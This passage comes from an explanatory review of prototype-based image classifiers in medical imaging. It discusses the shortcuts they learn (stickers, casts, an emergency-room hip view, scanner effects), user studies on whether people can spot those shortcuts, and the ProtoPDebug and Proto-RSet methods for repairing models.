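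Text on an X-ray has no bearing on whether the bone is healthy. It might predict the label if, for example, one department printed its text sideways and saw mostly healthy patients, but the reason for the association in MURA is unknown. Nauta and colleagues don't report what happens when the text is missing or appears on an abnormal X-ray, so it is also unknown how much the text affects the classifier's predictions. The text prototype has one of the ten highest weights for its class, which is good reason to suspect that it matters, but it would have little effect overall if the text were rare.

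The prototypes for "abnormal" mostly showed metal plates, screws and artificial shoulders. Like the chest drains, these are traces of treatment, but they are not a shortcut here because MURA's definition of "abnormal" includes hardware. They would be a shortcut in a model meant to find new fractures.

In a set of ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital, labelled "fracture" or "no fracture", one prototype for "fracture" matched plaster casts and splints. Doctors examine an ankle before putting it in a cast, so these X-rays came from follow-up visits, which the hospital had meant to exclude. The prototype thus revealed a mistake in the data collection, though it also matched a few images of soft tissue. Nauta and colleagues recommend removing the images in which such a prototype appears, so that casts can't become a shortcut.

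Most of the main ankle prototypes made medical sense. With a trauma surgeon's help, Nauta and colleagues matched one to a standard category of fracture in the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg, and another to a common fracture site on the inner side of the ankle. A few prototypes with lower weights showed soft tissue at the top of the foot, which had no apparent medical relevance. The model was right 77.3 per cent of the time, the lowest accuracy across the four collections, so sensible prototypes don't guarantee good performance.

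The stickers and the rotated text may both have counted as evidence of health because PIP-Net needs positive evidence for whichever class it chooses, and "normal" often means only that nothing is wrong. De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *PIPNet3D*, suggest this as the reason for a similar pattern in brain scans. They adapted PIP-Net to detect Alzheimer's disease and asked two radiologists whether each prototype lay in a region that the disease typically affects. The radiologists said yes for 87 per cent of the prototypes for Alzheimer's but only 54 per cent of those for healthy brains. A model that has to find evidence in every healthy image may use whatever those images have in common, including how they were taken.

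Some of the markers that PIP-Net learns have no effect on its classifications. In the first phase of training, which uses no labels, it formed prototypes of tags, markers and background that ended up with no weight for any class. Such prototypes are useful for checking a dataset, for instance for patients' names that are still visible, but they are not evidence of a shortcut.

### A hip view for patients who cannot move

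The hip X-rays came from the same Dutch hospital as the ankle X-rays. PIP-Net classified 94.0 per cent of the test images correctly, the second-best result of the four, with a far more even balance between the classes than for the skin lesions. Nauta and colleagues found that 20 of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence of a fracture appeared only in images taken from one particular angle.

Hospital staff use this view in the emergency room for patients who can't move, but it isn't part of the standard outpatient examination. Since a broken hip usually stops people from walking, the view itself predicts a fracture.

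These prototypes look normal to a layperson. They come from hip X-rays, which the model is meant to examine, and the edge of a bed is visible in only some of the images. To spot the problem, an inspector has to recognise the angle, know when the hospital uses it and work out what that implies about the patient. A neural network expert with no knowledge of emergency rooms would probably approve all 20 prototypes.

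The way the images were labelled may have made the model more likely to learn the shortcut. An examination usually includes several X-rays, and Nauta and colleagues gave each image the label of the whole examination. If a fracture is visible from one angle but not from another, the second image is still labelled "fracture". To fit that label, the model has to rely on something else in the image, which could be the view.

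When Nauta and colleagues disabled all the prototypes tied to this view, the model abstained on roughly half of the images taken from that angle. In one example, the fracture score dropped from 121.0 to zero. They conclude that the model had been classifying some of these images solely by their view.

That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it was for the stickers. A prototype that appears in only one view isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a broken bone looks different from different angles and may need a separate prototype for each. In the ankle model, one prototype for "no fracture" matched the ankle joint only in images taken from the front, and another matched the same joint from the side. Nauta and colleagues consider it medically reasonable to check that joint. Some of the 20 hip prototypes could also have been matching the fracture as seen from the emergency-room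 angle. Disabling them would then have removed good evidence along with the shortcut, and the model would still have abstained.

A camera angle can't be pasted into an image, so the natural test is to compare fracture patients with immobile patients who had the same view but turned out not to have a fracture. If a prototype matched both groups' images equally strongly, that would suggest it detects the view rather than broken bone. Nauta and colleagues don't report this comparison, or the accuracy of the hip model after the repair.

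The acquisition view is arguably fair evidence, like the sea behind a coastal bird, because patients who can't move are more likely to have a broken hip. But the doctor already knows that the patient can't move. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with a fracture and 10 per cent of those without one get this view (invented figures), so that seeing it multiplies the odds of a fracture by 8. A doctor who has already taken the patient's immobility into account might put the chance of a fracture at 50 per cent. If she treats the model's answer as new information, she will raise her estimate to 89 per cent, although the answer reflects only the immobility she has already counted.

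Abstaining is therefore sensible when the model detects only the acquisition view in an image. It is also inconvenient, because the model then gives no prediction for many of the emergency patients, who are the most likely to have a fracture.

Like the view, the model's two most heavily weighted fracture prototypes are doubtful cues. One is the prototype that matched the hip joint and possibly signs of arthritis. The other, on a bony prominence lower down the thigh bone, located the fracture in some images but was below it in others. Nauta and colleagues leave open whether these prototypes detect fractures or another shortcut.

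### Scanner differences that nobody can see

An inspector with the right training could in principle notice a sticker, a cast or an unusual view, but images can also differ in ways that are not visible in any single patch. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for such differences in collections of COVID-19 chest X-rays, using networks that each respond to one type of shortcut. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative images better than chance, the collection contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, contained shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither, so careful collection can evidently avoid the problem.

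A prototype that responded to sharpness would show a piece of lung and look as harmless as the prototypes in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with JPEG compression. Boland and colleagues add that shortcuts that span the whole image show up differently in a network's layers from shortcuts confined to one place. A prototype display draws on only one layer and illustrates it with a small crop.

Scanners are an obvious source of such differences. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how ordinary networks can lose accuracy when they learn from one scanner's images and then classify another's. A prototype model could be tested by checking whether its prototypes still match the same tissue, equally strongly, when the patient is scanned on a different machine. No such test seems to have been published for mammograms or MRI scans,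 although the literature is spread over many specialties and one may exist. Pathology slides would also suit this test, because laboratories stain them differently.

Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, trained ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third design on three public mammogram collections, one from China and another from two hospitals in Vietnam. They trained and tested on each collection separately, so the results don't show how a model trained on images from one country would perform on images from another. They also scored the quality of the prototypes, using radiologists' annotations of abnormal tissue in one of the collections, and concluded that it was not yet sufficient because too few prototypes were relevant, many mixed different kinds of abnormality, and there was too little variety.

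Their measure of relevance could expose a prototype of a text marker but not one of a scanner effect. It counts a prototype as relevant if, among the training images that match it best, at least one matching patch covers the centre of an annotated abnormality. A prototype that sat on a tumour but responded to a particular machine's contrast would pass, as would one that hit a tumour in one of those images and missed it in all the others. The same limit applies to expert opinion. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) reports that ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses agreed with a radiologist's view, which shows only that they were plausible.

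The brain-scan study by De Santi and colleagues has a similar gap. All 550 scans came from machines with a magnet strength of 1.5 tesla, so the study couldn't compare weaker and stronger scanners. Both radiologists noticed that one prototype for healthy brains showed enlarged fluid-filled spaces, a sign of Alzheimer's. Removing the prototypes whose appearance contradicted their class left average balanced accuracy at 82 per cent. But the radiologists were judging anatomy, so they could have missed a prototype that showed the right anatomy for its class but depended on a scanner's noise.

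*PANDA* (2026) comes closest to a real comparison. It also classifies Alzheimer's scans, but its prototypes are averages for a whole class instead of patches a user can inspect. Even its best version had a false-positive gap of 27 percentage points on 1.5-tesla scans, compared with 8 points on 3-tesla scans. The study concludes that aligning images with prototypes reduces scanner bias but doesn't eliminate it. This doesn't show how a ProtoPNet or a PIP-Net would behave, and scanner effects that the eye can't see remain largely untested in models of that kind.

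A direct test would need patients scanned on two machines within a short time, so that the anatomy stayed the same. The experimenter could then compare each prototype's score and location between the two scans. If the box stayed on the same tissue while the score changed, the prototype would be responding to the machine, and looking at its picture would not have shown this.

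## What people notice when they inspect prototypes

Nauta and colleagues knew about the stickers on the skin photographs before they trained their model. A reviewer checking a new model for a hospital without that knowledge has to notice something odd in a prototype and suspect that the model depends on it. Three user studies offer indirect evidence on whether people can do this. In two, participants judged prototype explanations, but the researchers had not planted a shortcut. In the third, some participants were not told about a shortcut, but the explanations they saw were not prototypes.

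### Believing the explanation of a wrong answer

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of the 950 participants knew little about machine learning. They saw explanations from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that show heatmaps without prototypes (GradCAM and BagNet). The prototype models classified birds, and the researchers hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

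In the agreement task, each participant saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. For ProtoPNet, they also rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph it had matched. These are the results for birds:

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
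| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. A ProtoPNet explanation encourages this bias because the user starts with the model's answer and then sees up to ten matches presented as support for it. However, the study had no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the trust came from the explanations. Some people may simply assume that a computer is right.

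ProtoPNet's explanations helped a little. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and users react as they did in this study, an answer has about an 85 per cent chance of being right when the user finds the explanation convincing. The chance is still 70 per cent when she finds it unconvincing, so her doubts are a weak reason to reject the answer.

In the distinction task, participants saw four possible answers for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the right one. Guessing would give 25 per cent. With ProtoPNet, participants chose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time on photographs that the model had classified correctly. With ProtoTree, they chose correctly 33.8 per cent of the time. In the ProtoTree version, they had to decide for themselves whether the last two prototypes in the tree were present in the photograph. They scored 86.5 per cent on questions about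 a simple decision tree, so the difficulty was probably in judging the pictures.

Kim and colleagues also compared people's similarity ratings with the models' scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06, or almost none. For ProtoPNet they found no significant correlation in either task and concluded that people and the model judge similarity differently. The ProtoPNet conclusion is less secure, because the ratings may have agreed moderately with the model's ranking in a test too small to confirm it. The rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and agreement would presumably have produced a negative value because rank 1 is the closest match. The published p-values are consistent with only ten data points, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in size to be significant.

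Shortcuts differ from wrong predictions because they usually give the right answer on ordinary test images. A printed mark also produces a very close match, so HIVE's participants would probably have believed a prediction based on one, and been correct. HIVE shows that feeling convinced is a poor check on a model, but it doesn't show what share of shortcuts people would miss.

Participants still valued explanations. They said they would prefer a model without them only if it were at least 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

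### Good prototypes and poor matches

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi and colleagues object to several features of HIVE. It used ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can cover more than the area that matched, and asked for graded ratings, which people may interpret differently. In their own study, they outlined the part of each heatmap with values above 70 per cent and asked participants to make simpler choices. These participants also came from Mechanical Turk but had to pass a qualifying test.

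They trained six prototype models on photographs of birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. The participants had three tasks:

- **Prototype:** decide whether the outlined region contains identifying parts of the subject and nothing else.
- **Match:** decide whether the outlined regions in the prototype and the test image show the same concept.
- **Decision:** guess which class the model chose, given its ten strongest prototypes.

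The figures below combine the three sets of photographs. SPARROW, a variant of ProtoPNet, was designed to give each prototype a clearer meaning. Deformable ProtoPNet, another variant, lets the parts of a prototype shift position.

| Model | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Decisions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
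| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

SPARROW's low score in the first column is encouraging for anyone who hopes to catch shortcuts by eye. Davoodi and colleagues attribute the score to a training term that pulls prototypes towards patches that recur often, which are usually background. If they are right, people without special training reject background patches when asked whether the patch belongs to the subject. But they don't report how many of the rejected prototypes were on the background.

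People accepted fewer than half of the matches for every model, including TesNet, whose prototypes they nearly always accepted. The instructions may have contributed, because they asked which of two matches was closer even though "both" was an option. Still, a reviewer should expect many poor matches in an ordinary model, so a poor match is only a weak warning sign. Reviewers might even accept matches to a scanner mark more often than matches to a lesion, because the mark looks the same every time. Asking whether the patch belongs to the subject is more likely to expose the mark.

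The high scores for guessing decisions are less impressive than they look, because participants could often have found the answer by counting, without looking at the birds. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence value, and the instructions told participants to use the numbers. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. On the bird photographs, this was true of just 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions.

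ProtoPNet could score 96 per cent in Davoodi and colleagues' study and 54.5 per cent in HIVE, by Kim and colleagues, because the first tested whether people could tell what the model had answered and the second tested whether they could tell which answer was right. A user could predict every answer a model gave without noticing that it relied on a scanner mark.

### Recent studies and clinicians

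Newer user studies mostly ask similar questions. *ProtoSSL* (2026) adapts Davoodi and colleagues' questions to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Participants judge whether a prototype is a good example of the diagnosis and whether its match to the test recording is convincing, based on the shape of the waveform. *ProDG* (2026), which adds prototypes to an already trained model, asks for ratings from 1 to 5 and tests whether people can pick the explanation that fits an image. Both sets of questions measure whether explanations are plausible or easy to use, but neither asks participants to find something in the explanations that shouldn't be there.

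*Tell me why* has a more useful procedure for a reviewer. For each of 77 prototypes, it draws 50 random images in which the prototype affected the prediction and records how many show the same thing. One prototype showed a bird's breast every time, and another showed a human in 82 per cent of images. Fifty matches make it much easier to tell what a prototype usually responds to. However, the score measures only consistency, so a prototype that always matched a hospital's text marker would score 100 per cent. The paper acknowledges that judging clinical usefulness would take a more complex study, with tasks like HIVE's.

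In Carloni's work on breast masses, a radiologist rated complete ProtoPNet explanations, each with two prototypes, and found them satisfactory for 89 per cent of the masses the model classified as malignant but only 50 per cent of those it classified as benign. In De Santi and colleagues' study of brain scans, radiologists also accepted more prototypes for disease than for health. The prototypes for healthy tissue might be weaker, or doctors might have clearer expectations of what disease looks like. Carloni's figures also come from only one radiologist.

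*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees. Eighteen said similar cases sometimes helped them make decisions, and another 15 said they helped in most cases, so comparing an image with examples would be familiar to many. Their main reason for wanting explanations was to have confidence and trust in the model. This is concerning because people in HIVE often believed wrong answers too.

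### Searching for a shortcut without being told about it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the study closest to the reviewer's situation, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but they tested explanations added to a network after training rather than prototype models. They planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes and checked that the model then assigned over 85 per cent of them to the cue's class.

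They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the table gives the medians. "Flawed" models relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
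|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a feature the user chooses to test, such as floppy ears or a tag. They led people to reject the flawed model only if those people had been told about possible shortcuts. Among people who hadn't been told, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the flawed one a median of 3. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but a neutral 3 wouldn't stop a hospital from using the model.

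The influential training images are the closest thing to prototypes in this study, because they explain a prediction by showing training examples. People who saw them gave both the sound and flawed models a median rating of 3, whether or not they knew about possible shortcuts, so the images didn't help them tell the models apart. Adebayo and colleagues also found that these images could be falsely reassuring. When a model relied on the spurious cue, its most influential training images came more often from the test image's own class, which would normally look like a good sign. A prototype of a scanner mark could reassure a reviewer in the same way, since its nearest patches would nearly all come from the diseased class.

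Two other findings probably carry over to prototype models. People do better when they know what to look for, and an explanation can highlight a cue that the model doesn't use. Heatmaps often highlighted the hospital tag even for models whose predictions rarely changed when the tag was added. A reviewer who sees a tag under a prototype's heatmap still needs to remove the tag and run the model again.

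One important limitation of other explanation methods applies less to prototype models. Heatmaps and influential training images reveal an unknown cue only if the user happens to choose an image that contains it, and concept scores reveal it only if she thinks to test for it. A prototype model presents its own list of patches from the training set, so a tag can appear there even if none of her test images has one. She still has to recognise the tag as a problem, and Adebayo and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that she will.

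Their pessimism about explanations added after training can also be disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure of how well such explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. But a measure can detect a difference that a person looking at the explanations would miss.

### How visible the cue is

How much a reviewer can find depends on the cue. A bright square, a coloured sticker or a line of text is easy to see if the model has a separate prototype for it and the software draws the patch in the right place. Nauta and colleagues found rotated text and plaster casts by looking through prototypes, and one prototype in Gautam and colleagues' backdoor experiment plainly showed the yellow square. But these researchers were examining their own models, so their success doesn't establish how often an outsider would notice such cues. The SPARROW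 results suggest that ordinary people can reject irrelevant patches if asked the right question. Inspection should catch many conspicuous cues, but the blurry heatmaps of the stop signs showed that it can miss some.

Other cues are visible but look normal to anyone without the relevant knowledge. Nauta and colleagues found one of these, the emergency-room hip view, by eye. This is the main evidence that inspection can catch such cues, but it is a single case, and there is no record of what they overlooked. Even with a trauma surgeon's help, they couldn't decide whether the two most important fracture prototypes were shortcuts. HIVE's participants had no relevant expertise, so its results may underestimate what a specialist could do.

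The specialist also needs to be asked the right question. A radiologist asked whether a prototype shows a medically relevant part of the body could reasonably approve the hip view. She would be more likely to spot the shortcut if asked which patients have X-rays like this and why. None of the clinician studies described here compares the two questions.

Even an expert can't recognise scanner noise or faint compression by eye, so inspection can't be expected to catch them. The prototypes in Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues provide related evidence from hand X-rays in which the planted cue was a hospital tag or a blurred background. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted cue, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag and only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur.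 Concept scores also failed to detect the blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically. A blurred background is easier to see than most scanner noise, so real scanner effects could be even harder to detect.

### Reviewing the whole model once

Even if people miss many cues, prototypes have a practical advantage over heatmaps of single predictions. Nauta and colleagues' four medical models used between 29 and 119 prototypes each. A reviewer could look through all of them in an afternoon, and the same prototypes would apply to every future patient. With heatmaps, she has to inspect images one at a time and work out the pattern herself, and the skin-lesion model alone had 19,190 training images.

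This matters most for rare cues. If a text marker appears on 1 per cent of images and a reviewer checks heatmaps for 50 randomly chosen images, there is a 61 per cent chance that none contains the marker. She would need about 300 images for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model has a prototype for the marker, it is already on the list of prototypes, and the prototype's last-layer weight gives some indication of whether it matters. A specialist's time is expensive, so a short list also makes it more realistic to have a surgeon or radiologist review the model.

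The advantage shrinks as the number of prototypes grows. A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes, and Davoodi and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 40 is much harder than keeping track of 20, while 100 is as unmanageable as 1,000. They are describing someone who tries to keep the whole model in mind. A reviewer can instead check patches one by one, but may then not realise that several prototypes share the same faint cue.

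Using very few prototypes can make them hard to interpret. A TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each animal group, reached about 88 per cent accuracy, but its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. Each prototype had to cover too many different images, so a reviewer could examine all seven and still not know what the model was responding to.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) claim in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* that users can easily identify flaws in a ProtoPNet. Their user study can't support that claim for unknown shortcuts, because they told the 31 participants what to look for.

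## Removing or forbidding a wrong prototype after it is found

A reviewer who finds a prototype of a scanner mark can prune it by setting its last-layer weights to zero. Pruning repaired most of the damage in the skin-lesion model that Nauta and colleagues trained, but very little in the stop-sign models of Gautam and colleagues. It also doesn't help the model use better evidence. Two later methods try to fix this. ProtoPDebug trains the model further, with a penalty on prototypes that resemble the rejected patch. Proto-RSet keeps the remaining prototypes unchanged and searches for new last-layer weights that work about as well without the rejected one.

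### How ProtoPDebug forbids a patch

Bontempelli and colleagues designed ProtoPDebug as a loop. For each prototype, the software shows the user the five or ten training images that match it best. If the user says a match falls on something irrelevant, the software cuts out the box containing 95 per cent of the prototype's activation, passes the cut-out through the network and adds the result to a list of forbidden patches. The ban can cover one class or all of them. The user can also put good patches on a second list. The software then retrains the model with two extra losses, and the loop repeats until the user has no objections.

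Let $v$ be the number of classes, $P_y$ the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ its forbidden patches and $G_y$ its good ones. With sim as the similarity between two vectors, the extra losses are:

$$\text{Forgetting} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p\in P_y,\,f\in F_y}\text{sim}(p,f)$$

$$\text{Remembering} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\min_{p\in P_y,\,g\in G_y}\text{sim}(p,g)$$

The forgetting loss takes the prototype in each class that is closest to a forbidden patch and penalises its similarity to that patch. In the bird experiments, Bontempelli and colleagues multiplied this loss by 100. With five classes, a prototype at a squared distance of 0.01 from a forbidden patch adds about 92 to the total loss, and one at a distance of 1 adds about 14. Guessing evenly among five classes gives a cross-entropy of 1.6, so the forgetting loss strongly pushes the prototype away from the patch.

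The remembering loss rewards similarity between a class's prototypes and its good patches, so that the model keeps useful prototypes while it unlearns bad ones. Bontempelli and colleagues switched it off for the bird images and used it only in the last round for the radiographs.

This feedback takes less work than marking the irrelevant pixels in every training image, because rejecting one patch also penalizes similar patches in other images. The penalty continues during later training, which makes it harder for the model to relearn the same cue.

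Two details of the training limit what the method can fix. Bontempelli and colleagues froze the convolutional network, so forbidding a patch moves the prototypes but doesn't change the vectors the network produces. If the vector for a bird's wing also carries information about the branch below it, that information remains. They also switched off projection because they noticed it tended to pull prototypes towards the confounds. Their final prototypes are therefore not exact copies of training patches, and anyone who projected them afterwards would need to inspect them again.

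Bontempelli and colleagues published a revised version of the work at the ICLR conference in 2023. The results below come from the 2022 preprint.

### Coloured squares on birds

The first experiment used five species from CUB-200. For three of the species, Bontempelli and colleagues pasted a coloured square at a random position in every training photograph, with a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. Each species had two prototypes, and ProtoPDebug received one example of each square as a forbidden patch.

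An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test photographs than a ProtoPNet trained on images without squares. ProtoPDebug did about as well as the model trained without squares. IAIA-BL, another method, which uses pixel masks, did worse than that even with a mask for every training image.

This is good evidence that the model had learned to recognise the birds, whereas pruning in the stop-sign experiment left the model unable to recognise most bare signs. But the bird photographs used for testing had no squares, so the result doesn't show whether a square could still mislead the model. Bontempelli and colleagues don't report a test with one species' square pasted onto photographs of another species, which would have measured this directly.

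Even with the squares forbidden, the model sometimes learned a prototype of water instead. Nobody had put water on the list.

### Branches give way to a chain

The second experiment dealt with natural backgrounds. Bontempelli and colleagues trained on the 20 species that backgrounds affected most, corrected the worst five, and tested on photographs with shuffled backgrounds.

After the user rejected the first round's prototypes of branches and sky, the model mostly avoided relearning them, but it learned a prototype of a chain for one of the species for which it had relied on branches. The user rejected that prototype too, and no prototypes needed rejecting after the second round of corrections.

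The chain is to be expected given the training objective. Forbidding branches penalizes one cue but leaves every other cue that goes with the species as useful as before. Suppose a wing prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.3 from every photograph of a species, and half of the photographs also contain a chain that a second prototype could match at a distance of 0.05 (invented figures). Adding the chain prototype cuts the clustering loss from 0.3 to 0.175. The forgetting loss doesn't penalize this prototype, because a chain doesn't look like a branch.

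The next table gives the results for the five species. Activation precision is the share of a prototype's strongest activation that falls on the bird, averaged here over each species' two prototypes.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
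| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Mean F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The preprint reports that mean activation precision rose from 0.68 to 0.88, but the 0.68 matches the average for only the first prototype of each species. The starting average across both prototypes is 0.72.

More than half of the total gain in F1 came from the green violetear. Without it, the average gain is 0.03, which is small for a test set with about 28 photographs per species and no reported repeats. The flycatcher's prototypes moved clearly onto the bird, yet the model hardly got better at recognising it. Moving a prototype off the background removes a spurious cue, but the model still needs a useful one, and a small, plain bird may have few features that two prototypes can detect.

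Activation precision also relies on ProtoPNet's enlarged grid, which can place a match in the wrong part of the photograph. A high score shows that the heatmap is on the bird, but the match may still depend on other parts of the photograph.

### COVID-19 radiographs

Bontempelli and colleagues also tried ProtoPDebug on the chest X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues had used to show how easily networks learn shortcuts. The training set had 250 images of COVID-19 and 7,390 images without disease, from different sources. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images from Spain.

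The user rejected only obvious mistakes, such as prototypes on the arms, the elbows or the area outside the body. After three rounds of corrections, F1 on the Spanish images rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

This large improvement started from an extremely low score. The preprint doesn't specify how it calculated F1 for this experiment. If the figure is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, a model that predicted "COVID-19" for every test image would get 0.26, exactly what the uncorrected model got. This fits the preprint's observation that the uncorrected model predicted COVID-19 too often. On the same assumption, tossing a coin for each image would give about 0.49, so the corrected model was only slightly better than chance.

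If F1 instead refers only to the positive class, answering "COVID-19" every time would give 0.51, so 0.54 is still weak. The corrections evidently stopped the model from giving nearly everyone the same answer but didn't produce a useful detector.

This was a hard test for any method that rejects visible patches, because the sources of the two classes could also differ in contrast or sharpness. A user can reject a patch that shows an elbow, but no single patch contains the contrast of the whole image, and the loop ends as soon as the remaining prototypes look acceptable. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that a medical expert could give more detailed feedback about the lungs, which might help with the visible cues.

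### How Proto-RSet finds other weights

Retraining a ProtoPNet each time someone objects to a prototype is slow. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this by working out in advance which last layers would perform nearly as well as the best one. They call the method Proto-RSet, after the "Rashomon set", the set of models that perform about equally well on the same data.

Proto-RSet keeps the network and prototypes fixed and allows each prototype to count only towards its own class. The model then has one adjustable weight per prototype. Let $w$ be the list of weights, $w^*$ the best list and $L$ the training loss, which here is cross-entropy plus a small penalty on large weights. Near the best list, the loss is roughly a bowl:

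$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{T}H\,(w-w^*)$$

The matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights change, singly or together. Donnelly and colleagues accept every list of weights whose loss is at most 10 per cent above the minimum. These lists fill an ellipse around the best one when there are two prototypes, or an ellipsoid when there are more.

To remove a prototype, the software looks for the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If that part exists, every list of weights in it meets the user's request, and the user can remove another prototype in the same way. If it doesn't exist, the software reports that removing the prototype would raise the loss too much.

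In an invented example, two prototypes of one class have weights of 3 and 2, the minimum loss is 0.200, and the limit is 0.220. Both diagonal entries of $H$ are 0.02, and the entries that link the two prototypes are 0.018 because the prototypes tend to respond to the same training images. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second at 2 raises the loss to 0.290, which is over the limit. But if the second weight rises to 4.7, the loss is only 0.217, so the removal is allowed. If the two prototypes were unrelated, the linking entries would be zero, changing the second weight wouldn't help, and the software would reject the removal.

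The real models behave the same way. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype from a bird model, the weight of another roughly doubled. They tested the method on birds, cars and dogs with six networks, removing up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each model. Test accuracy held steady, and each removal took a few seconds at most.

Proto-RSet also guarantees that a removed prototype has a weight of exactly zero. The tested alternative, refitting the last layer with a penalty on the rejected prototypes' weights, allowed some of those weights to come back.

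### What the participants removed

The user study was a larger version of the coloured-squares experiment. Donnelly and colleagues pasted squares onto the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species in CUB-200, using a different colour for each species, and left the validation and test photographs unaltered. Each square was a fifth as wide and as high as the photograph. The researchers chose a model with a large gap between its training and validation accuracy, and confirmed by eye that it had learned the squares.

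Fifty-one people from Prolific, an online marketplace for paid studies, completed the task of removing the prototypes that focused on a square. Donnelly and colleagues rejected 20 submissions because the person had found at most two of the 27 clearest examples or had removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. The other 31 people removed an average of 80.8 of the 1,509 prototypes. They took an average of 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing time.

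Donnelly and colleagues then applied other methods to the same lists of rejected prototypes. Changes in accuracy are measured on the unaltered validation photographs and given with the standard deviation across users.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 points |
| Pruning alone | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 points |
| Pruning, then refitting the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 points |
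| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 points |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug, and its results varied far less. ProtoPDebug was slightly better on average, but its standard deviation was 10.4 points, so some users must have ended up with a much worse model. Proto-RSet had almost the same accuracy as an ordinary refit, so its main advantages over refitting are speed and the guarantee of zero weights.

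Pruning alone caused a loss of 6.4 points on these photographs, which had no squares, so removing prototypes that responded only to squares should have made little difference. Some of the rejected prototypes probably also carried useful information about the bird, or gave their species a baseline score even without a good match. The participants may also have removed some prototypes that had nothing to do with squares. They removed three times as many as Donnelly and colleagues considered clearly confounded, although that stricter count left out some prototypes that were mostly on a square.

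Removing prototypes also left some that were visibly on squares. Using feedback from one randomly chosen user who had found all 27 clear examples, Donnelly and colleagues counted 7 prototypes in the Proto-RSet model and 21 in the ProtoPDebug model that still had most of their box on a square. The user hadn't rejected the 7 in the Proto-RSet model, whereas ProtoPDebug could keep or relearn squares despite the feedback.

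Donnelly and colleagues report no test on photographs with squares after the removals, so the study doesn't show whether the repaired models still depended on squares. They could have tested this by pasting each species' square onto photographs of other species, before and after the removals, and counting how many predictions changed. Accuracy on photographs without squares fell by half a point, so there is no sign that the repair improved bird recognition.

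### A guarantee based on the training data

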